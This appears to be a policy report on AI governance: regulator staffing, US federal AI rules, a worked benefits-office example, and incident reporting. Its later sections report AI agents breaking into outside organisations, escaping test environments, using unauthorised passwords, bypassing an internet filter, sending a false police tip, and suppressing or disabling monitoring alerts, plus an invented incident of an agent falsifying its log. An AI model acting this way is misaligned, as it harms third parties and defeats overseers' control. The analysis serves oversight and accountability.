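The European Commission's AI Office had few people to work on AI safety before it gained its enforcement powers. An Agence Europe headline from that time gave the figure as 40 of its 140 staff. The office has since sought about 40 more contract staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and operations staff, with applications due by 8 September, according to Forkast.

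Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six people. If each of the office's evaluations took a team that size, its 40 safety staff could carry out six at once, leaving only four people to read the answers from more than 30 companies. Some of the safety staff probably do legal or policy work, so the office could not use everyone this way.

A report by the think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain later joined other groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter to EU leaders. The signatories pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing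 power and test results.

A regulator's powers and staff have to grow together. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but only if it notices that the answer is misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its monitors catch 99% of dangerous behaviour. A lawyer can check that the reply arrived on time and answered the question, but it takes someone who has built or attacked such a monitor to ask whether the 99% was measured on easy examples and how many of the company's agents the monitor doesn't cover.

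An institute without legal powers is probably more useful than a regulator in the weeks before a release, when a developer wants honest technical advice and there is no time for proceedings, but a regulator is more useful when the developer has something to hide. The EU can get some of both advantages by appointing experienced outsiders to run its evaluations, so that a few officials decide what to demand from developers and the outside experts assess it. It would still need enough specialists on staff to choose those experts well and understand their findings. The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the Commission warned in July that this depends on governments giving them adequate resources.

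The three American states with frontier AI laws designed them to require less technical work from officials. California sends developers' incident reports to its emergency services office. New York has created an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois gives most of the new duties to its emergency management agency and will leave the technical checking to auditors that developers hire.

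The money that New York and Illinois collect from large developers should make it easier to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. Illinois will need some of these people even though private auditors will do most of the work, because from 2028 its officials will receive audit reports that the developers have redacted. Someone at the agency or in the attorney general's office will have to recognise when a redacted passage matters.

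## How public bodies govern the AI they use

Governments also use the kind of AI they supervise. US agencies reported about 3,600 uses in 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the increase came from fuller reporting, as when NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects. The total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

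An agency that buys AI usually knows little about how the developer trained the model. But it can test the product on thousands of its own past cases, whose outcomes are known. It also has more reason to be careful than most buyers, because if a benefits office wrongly refuses someone, that person can't apply to a competing office.

### The steps and the US rules

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run. On 3 April 2025 it issued two memoranda. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), covers the use of AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers buying it. A law-journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such documents "intermediate instruments",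 which turn general principles into structures and procedures.

| Step | What the agency does | What the memoranda require |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its uses of AI | An update every year, with a public version |
| Classification | Decides how badly a wrong output could hurt someone | Extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses |
| Assessment | Writes down the purpose, data and likely harms before launch | Comments from a colleague who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
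| Contract | Secures access, notice of changes and a way out | No training of commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent |
| Testing | Tries the system on its own cases | Test data that the supplier cannot see |
| Human review | Decides who can overrule the system | Trained operators and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Monitoring | Keeps checking after launch | Tests and periodic human checks for harm |
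| Appeal | Lets people challenge a decision | Timely human review, "when appropriate" |
| Withdrawal | Switches the system off | An end to any high-impact use that lacks the safeguards |

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memo presumes that a long list of uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding claims for benefits. High-impact uses require seven minimum practices: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

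Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who keeps the inventory, tracks high-impact uses and sets up the process for independent review. The officer must also promote AI across the agency and can waive its safeguards. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that separates its risk roles would not have one executive both promote AI and oversee its risks. The largest agencies must also have a governance board led by the deputy head. The board could restrain an officer who promotes AI too strongly, although the officer is its vice-chair.

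To waive a practice, the officer must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them. This exemption could matter more than the waivers, since most uses in the 2025 inventory were pilots or not yet in operation.

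Neither memorandum has an expiry date. Federal personnel officials applied M-25-21 to hiring in August 2026, and inspectors audited the tax agency's compliance with it that autumn, so the rules were probably still in force in December.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop those uses. No public count of how many succeeded seems to exist. The closest substitute is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies and read their inventories. The results varied widely:

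- The Department of Labor and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said they had complied. The VA filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation and withdrew or retired four others.
- NASA also claimed to have the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it had not finished its monitoring procedures or independently reviewed its one high-impact use.
- The State Department listed no established appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not met every requirement for its one such use in operation.
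- The Department of Energy reclassified its two high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which exempted them.
- Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered nor published an updated inventory.

Among the agencies described in detail, only Labor and the VA claimed full compliance without FedScoop finding a gap in their records. Even for these two, a completed field shows only that someone reported a test, and outsiders can't tell whether the test was good.

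Homeland Security's silence is the most worrying, because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year.

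### Who decides that a use is high-impact

An agency can avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 uses in that category in its 2025 inventory, compared with 23% of uses at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Differences in the agencies' work may explain part of the gap, and nobody has shown that the health department misclassified anything. But the department had removed the high-impact label from a system that processes data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families, and it did not answer questions about why.

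M-25-21 provides some protection against agencies classifying AI uses in whatever way is convenient. If a use is on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, an official who thinks it isn't must tell the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. The difficult cases depend on how the words "principal basis" are interpreted.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, interpreted the rules on high-impact AI for hiring in a memorandum of 27 August 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that an AI summary of an applicant's documents is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official examines the documents and decides independently. If the official simply approves what the AI suggests, the summary is a principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

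This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how staff work when they are busy, and the agency has to classify the system before it knows that. Staff may read every file in the first month and hardly any by the sixth. An agency that relies on independent review should therefore measure it, for example by recording how long officials keep the original documents open and how often they reject the system's suggestions. If they almost never do, the agency should reconsider its classification.

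### What to put in the contract

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It doesn't cover ordinary commercial software with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

The memorandum's strongest provision concerns testing. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly and require the supplier to provide the access and time this takes. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own data, as close as possible to what the system will handle, and should keep that data from the supplier so that the supplier can't tune the product to the test. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must then watch closely and get enough detail to repeat them where practicable. The memorandum encourages, but does not require, some other useful terms, such as a right to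 return to the previous version when a new one performs worse.

Since 19 October 2026, agencies have also had a standard clause for large language models bought through the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency. The clause lets the government suspend a model at any time and run automated tests on it. Suppliers must report security incidents within 72 hours and provide a record of the steps an agent took, but need not explain its internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the output noticeably more biased or less accurate, or weakens the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

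Contractors often build their products on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor remains responsible, and may depend on the model's developer to tell it about changes and incidents. An agency should ask for proof that the contractor's agreement with the developer requires such notice. It should also ask for logs explicitly, because GSA's final clause excludes logs and metadata from the outputs it defines as government data, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains.

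Part of the clause, which lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", would be hard for anyone to test. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what this meant and that it could mean very different things to different people. An official could use such a vague term to reject a supplier for political reasons, and the supplier would struggle to prove it had complied.

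### Britain, Canada and the European Union

| | UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | EU: fundamental-rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The department that uses the tool | The department that uses the system | The public body, or private provider of public services, that uses a listed high-risk system |
| Who checks it | The department, with a central team looking over the record | The department, plus expert peer review at the three higher impact levels | Nobody has to approve it; the national supervisory authority receives the results |
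| What the public sees | A record of the tool, its purpose, data, risks and human oversight | The completed assessment, and the peer review or a summary of it | For public authorities, a summary in an EU database, with exceptions such as policing |
| When it applies | Central government policy since 2024 | Mandatory for federal departments since 2020 | From 2 December 2027 |

The British standard mainly promotes transparency. It covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. A journalist can use a record to find out that a tool exists and who is responsible for it, but a public body can meet the standard by accurately recording a bad tool. Departments were also slow to publish records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 by January that year.

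Canada's assessment affects how a department may use an AI system. Officials answer a long questionnaire about the system, and the score places it on one of four levels. From the second level up, the department must have experts review the system and must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The reviewers can be academics, a specialist firm or officials from another government body. At the top two levels, a person must also make the final decision.

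The Canadian method rightly gives departments credit for good safeguards, but that credit can remove one of the most important safeguards, the requirement that a person make the final decision. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets 15% off its risk score. A system with a raw score of 58% would be at the third level, which starts just above 50% and carries this requirement. The reduction lowers its score to about 49%, so the requirement no longer applies.

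Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public body to assess, before first use, how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and how those affected can complain. This assessment covers the particular office and the people it serves, unlike the provider's conformity assessment. The supervisory authority does not have to read it before the body starts using the system, so a superficial assessment could go unnoticed until someone complains.

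The Canadian peer review is the best pre-launch check of the three because someone outside the project has to examine the system. M-25-21 also requires an independent reviewer, but that person works for the same agency and may hesitate to criticise a project its leaders want.

### What public auditors found

Most public audits so far have looked at whether agencies have the people and documents they need, and few have tested the AI itself.

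In autumn 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five high-impact AI systems that help choose which tax returns to look at more closely. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older rules. Only one of the five had records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS teams said they had checked the data and found it suitable. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November.

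The auditors found missing records but did not show that the systems had picked the wrong taxpayers. Without the missing tests, however, neither the IRS nor a taxpayer can show whether the choices were fair.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of demonstrated harm. A government computer system spread people's annual income evenly over the year and wrongly concluded that many had claimed too much in benefits. A federal court described in 2021 how the government had unlawfully collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The system used simple averaging, not AI, but it shows the evidence an auditor would need to demonstrate harm: the correct decision in each case, the actual decision, and what the difference cost.

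The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has concentrated on guidance and staffing. For a report in March 2026, it asked a panel of experts to identify the main privacy challenges in using AI, then compared their list with guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges and partly addressed the others, as Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. One gap was how to audit systems that handle sensitive information, as most systems in a benefits office do. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, GAO urged agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

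GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 on responsible AI at the Defense Department, states that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February. By then, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still unfinished in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the council where officials discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

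Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, and 37% of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. Like the American inventories, the survey is more useful for judging how widely AI is used than how well it works.

### A benefits office buys an assistant

Suppose a federal agency has 50 caseworkers who decide 10,000 benefit claims a month. It wants to buy a general-purpose AI assistant to read each claimant's documents, summarise them and suggest a decision.

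The agency first has to classify the use. Its caseworkers work a total of 8,000 hours a month, or 48 minutes per claim. The agency hopes the assistant will halve the time per claim to 24 minutes. If it takes 30 minutes to read a typical file properly, caseworkers won't have time to check the assistant's suggestions independently, even if the written procedure requires it. The agency should therefore treat the use as high-impact.

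It should ask the supplier for:

- the name and version of the underlying model, and a promise of notice before it changes
- reports by outside evaluators, with the faults they found and what the developer did about each
- known weaknesses, such as handwritten forms or particular languages
- a history of security incidents, and details of where claimants' data will go
- searchable logs of every request, the documents used and the suggestion made.

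None of this shows how the assistant will perform in this particular office. Only the agency can find out:

- how many wrong decisions its caseworkers make without the assistant
- how often the assistant is wrong on the agency's own claims, and for which claimants
- how often caseworkers notice when it is wrong
- what a wrongly refused family goes through, and how long an appeal takes.

To get these figures, the agency asks senior staff to decide 1,000 past claims again. They find that 20 of the original decisions, or 2%, were wrong, which amounts to 200 wrong decisions a month across the office. The assistant gives a wrong suggestion on 60 of the same claims, or 6%, which would be 600 a month. In a trial, caseworkers catch three-quarters of its mistakes. If they never overrule a correct suggestion, 150 wrong decisions a month would remain, compared with 200 before.

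The number of wrong decisions depends on the caseworkers' attention as much as on the assistant. If they get used to it and catch only half of its mistakes, the number rises to 300 a month. To do no worse than before, they have to catch at least two-thirds.

The agency therefore monitors final decisions. Every month, senior staff recheck 500 randomly chosen claims without seeing the assistant's suggestions. The agency will switch the assistant off if more than 3% of these decisions (16 or more) are wrong. Across all claims, a 3% error rate would mean 300 wrong decisions a month, 100 more than without the assistant.

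With a limit of 2%, a sample of 500 would exceed the limit by chance about 40% of the time, even if the true rate had stayed at 2%. The 3% limit reduces these false alarms to about one month in 20. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the monthly check would detect the change about 85% of the time. It would miss a rise to 3% in more than half of all months, so the agency should also add up its results over several months. The agency can't rely on appeals to reveal the problem, because some people who are wrongly refused don't appeal.

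An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of claimants, or 500 a month, need an interpreter, and the office gets 10% of their claims wrong, while the error rate for everyone else stays at 2%. The overall rate is then 2.4%, below the limit, although 50 of the 500 get a wrong decision every month. A random sample of 500 claims from all claimants would include only about 25 from this group, too few to estimate its error rate reliably, so the agency should take a separate, larger sample from the group and set an error limit for it.

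The office should stop using the assistant at once, whatever its error rate, after certain events, for example if the assistant shows a caseworker another claimant's records or the supplier changes the model without notice. The GSA clause allows the supplier seven days to report a harmful change. If the supplier took all seven, the office would decide about 2,300 claims before learning of the change.

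Claimants who appeal need a person to review their documents again, preferably someone who hasn't seen the AI assistant's summary. They may also need the summary to show where a mistake began. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI output is an official record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it to make a decision. Staff can still destroy some intermediate records once a later document replaces them. The agency should therefore keep every summary and suggestion at least until the time for appeals has passed.

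The agency also has to be able to manage without the assistant. Saving 24 minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month frees 4,000 hours, the work of 25 caseworkers. If the agency cuts those 25 posts and later has to switch the assistant off, it can decide only half of its claims on time. Its managers would be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running, because switching it off would keep 5,000 people a month waiting for a decision. The agency should keep enough trained staff to handle the claims by hand, at least until the assistant has stayed below the limit for a year.

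## Acting on findings and incidents

The benefits office can switch off a faulty assistant because it has kept enough staff to work without one. An AI developer that finds a fault in its own agents has a harder choice, since stopping may delay a training run or a launch while competitors continue. It will decide better if it has already agreed who can stop the work and what has to happen before the work restarts.

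### From a finding to a repair

Take the company whose assessor found three agents using passwords that nobody had given them. The assessor graded each breach, and the grade determines how quickly the company must act. A minor breach can wait until the next working day, but the company must act sooner on one that exposed customers' medical records.

The company then limits the harm, without waiting to learn the cause. Staff stop the agents, cancel the passwords and copy the logs to a place where the agents can't alter them. They should also keep a secured copy of the model for investigators. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the outside investigators had no access to it.

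One named person is made responsible for the repair and given a deadline. If that person misses the deadline, the agents should stay off the affected work, because otherwise the repair will probably be delayed whenever a launch is close. The repair also has to address the cause. Cancelling three exposed passwords ends those breaches, but agents will find more passwords if employees keep leaving them in shared files.

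Somebody who didn't make the repair should test it on enough new cases to tell whether it worked. Suppose agents used a planted password in 3% of trials before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that no agent used the password in 50 new trials. With 100 trials, the chance falls to about 5%.

Meanwhile, the company has to first tell customers whose records an agent opened, so that they can look for damage. It then has to tell the board committee, the assessor and, where the law requires it, the authorities. Other developers may need a warning too. ITPro reported that a single outside testing firm, Irregular, was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a prompt warning from whichever company noticed first might have helped the others.

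The company should publish what it repaired and who retested it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The Belfer Center found that companies rarely do this, so readers of most assessment reports can't tell whether anything changed.

### Who can stop the work

The engineer on night duty should be able to stop a training run without asking anyone. A pause wastes computing time, but the company can save the model's state and resume later, whereas it can't undo an intrusion into somebody else's computers. Some stops will be needless. The company should use them to improve its alerts and never punish an engineer for a stop made in good faith, or engineers will start waiting for a second opinion.

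Restarting work should be harder than stopping it, and should require the same two signatures as a release, from the executive responsible and the chief risk officer. If they disagree, the work stays stopped and the question goes to the board committee, with both views in writing, within a fixed time such as three working days.

An outside assessor may still think the committee made the wrong decision. The assessor's contract could name a regulator to which it may report a severe fault that the company hasn't fixed, even if it can't publish the details. The regulator also needs the power to act. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but a state attorney general generally has to ask a court for an order.

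From January 2027, an Illinois law will protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, according to Morrison Foerster. The protection applies if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report through the attorney general's hotline. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any the report implicates.

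### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Regime | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a police or public safety authority |
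| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | The new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a police or public safety authority |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened; 24 hours for imminent danger | The emergency management agency and the attorney general; for the 24-hour notice, a police or public safety authority |
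| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act: without undue delay. The Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

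A company can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline long before it understands what caused the incident. Illinois asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents. A state agency will publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2029.

The state definitions leave out many incidents. If an agent breaks into a company and copies its data but injures nobody, the developer has to report this only if the agent also deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill,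 SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the outcome a mistake.

OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law, proposing in August that California amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* explains that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security. Monitoring would help developers notice more incidents, but the law would not require them to report them all unless it also widened its definition of an incident.

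None of the four regimes requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. The duties in the table are owed to public authorities, though data protection law or a contract may require the developer to tell the organisation too.

### One incident, hour by hour

The following incident is invented. The developer sells its model in all three states and the EU, and has signed the EU Code. Times are in Chicago time, on Tuesday 9 March 2027.

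- 2:10 a.m. An agent doing internal software work falsifies its activity log and enters the network of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Dublin.
- 2:50 a.m. A separate monitor, which watches network traffic, raises an alert. Eight minutes later the duty engineer stops the run, cancels the agent's passwords and saves the logs.
- 4:30 a.m. Security staff discover that the agent changed a system in Chicago that handles medication orders. They phone the hospital, which switches to paper. Patients may be in danger, so the company has until 4:30 a.m. on Wednesday to notify a public safety authority. It calls one at once.
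- 7 a.m. The head of security grades the incident as severe and stops every other run that uses the same set-up.
- 11 a.m. The hospital reports that one patient received a wrong dose and is recovering. Loss of control has now caused an injury, so the company clearly has a critical safety incident under all three state laws.

Counting from 11 a.m., the company must report to Illinois and New York by 11 a.m. on Friday 12 March, and to California by 24 March. Under the EU Code, it has until Sunday 14 March to report the cybersecurity breach. If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the deadline would have been Thursday 11 March.

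A lawyer could argue that the state deadlines began earlier, when staff first saw the falsified log. The company avoids the argument by sending a short report on Wednesday to the EU's AI Office and every state authority entitled to one, including both in Illinois. Under the Code, the company should then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The agents stay stopped until a tester from another team has tried and failed to make them falsify a log again, and both executives have signed.

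### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI took much longer than 40 minutes to notice the Hugging Face attack. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Diario TI notes that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and stopped them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day. It disclosed the attack quickly once it knew, but it could not help Hugging Face for a week after the attack ended.

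Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It published its technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

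Disclosure was worse in the Australian case. According to IBTimes UK's account of the California complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian authorities weeks after learning of the access. Until then, the authorities had no reason to check what the models had read or to close the gap. OpenAI later said it had notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and continued a broader review of its models' activity. Those are sensible remedies, but OpenAI could easily have phoned the authorities on the day it learned of the access.

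Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that software planted by one model ran on 15 systems. Detection was slow partly because Anthropic had been checking very little of the activity in which the incidents happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

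In October, Anthropic's models tried to access several government sites, and one sent a false tip about a homicide to police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anthropic had already paused some of its riskier work, so either the pause did not cover the activity that caused these incidents or the repairs were incomplete.

### The decisions to stop

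OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In the same update it reported stronger containment and wider monitoring.

The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked the pause to this agent, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI had just disclosed those incidents, which included visits to Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites. *FTC Opens Probe of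 AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI maintained the models had read only public information and had not compromised the systems.

OpenAI promised to resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It would have been easier to hold the company to a pass mark, such as no escapes in a stated number of attempts by an outside team.

Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Release decisions should work this way, with the company testing a model against a requirement and withholding it if it fails.

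Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February to remove its general pledge to pause, so the decision that summer rested on its managers' judgement.

The pauses count in favour of voluntary controls, because both companies accepted delays that no authority had ordered. But most of the pauses followed an incident that the controls had failed to prevent, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. A developer under more financial pressure could continue despite the same evidence.

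Outsiders could confirm very little of this. They could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale in October, but a training pause happens inside a company's data centres. Electricity use would not prove a pause, because the same computers can serve customers instead. An assessor could check by comparing the list of training runs with the records of computing use for those weeks. Developers could agree to this in advance, so that an assessor can confirm the next pause while it is happening.

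### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget, relaying an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The source added that the agency plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it may use the marketing materials to compare what a company told customers about safety with its incident records.

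When it confirmed the inquiry, the FTC did not disclose whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, announced it the next day and sued on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

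OpenAI acknowledges that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hugging Face has also given its own account of the intrusion.

The state's explanation of those facts is still an allegation. Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and that its culture put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The warnings two employees sent before the attack may help his case, but a court would have to decide what OpenAI's leaders knew and whether its public statements were misleading.

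According to the complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a description of each case, outsiders can't tell whether the other 53 or more were all minor escapes that harmed nobody or included serious ones.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press.

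The complaint also concerns agents that OpenAI used internally. Bonta says the company reported in early October that these agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This behavior is closer to the deception that SB 53 covers than the Hugging Face attack was, though a lawyer could still dispute whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

Bonta relies on older and broader laws. His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because much of the harm it describes has not happened.

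The penalties would be minor for OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though another way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The orders Bonta wants could matter more, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up profits from the practices he challenges.

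Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. By early December, there was no sign of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's first detailed reply may not come before mid-December.
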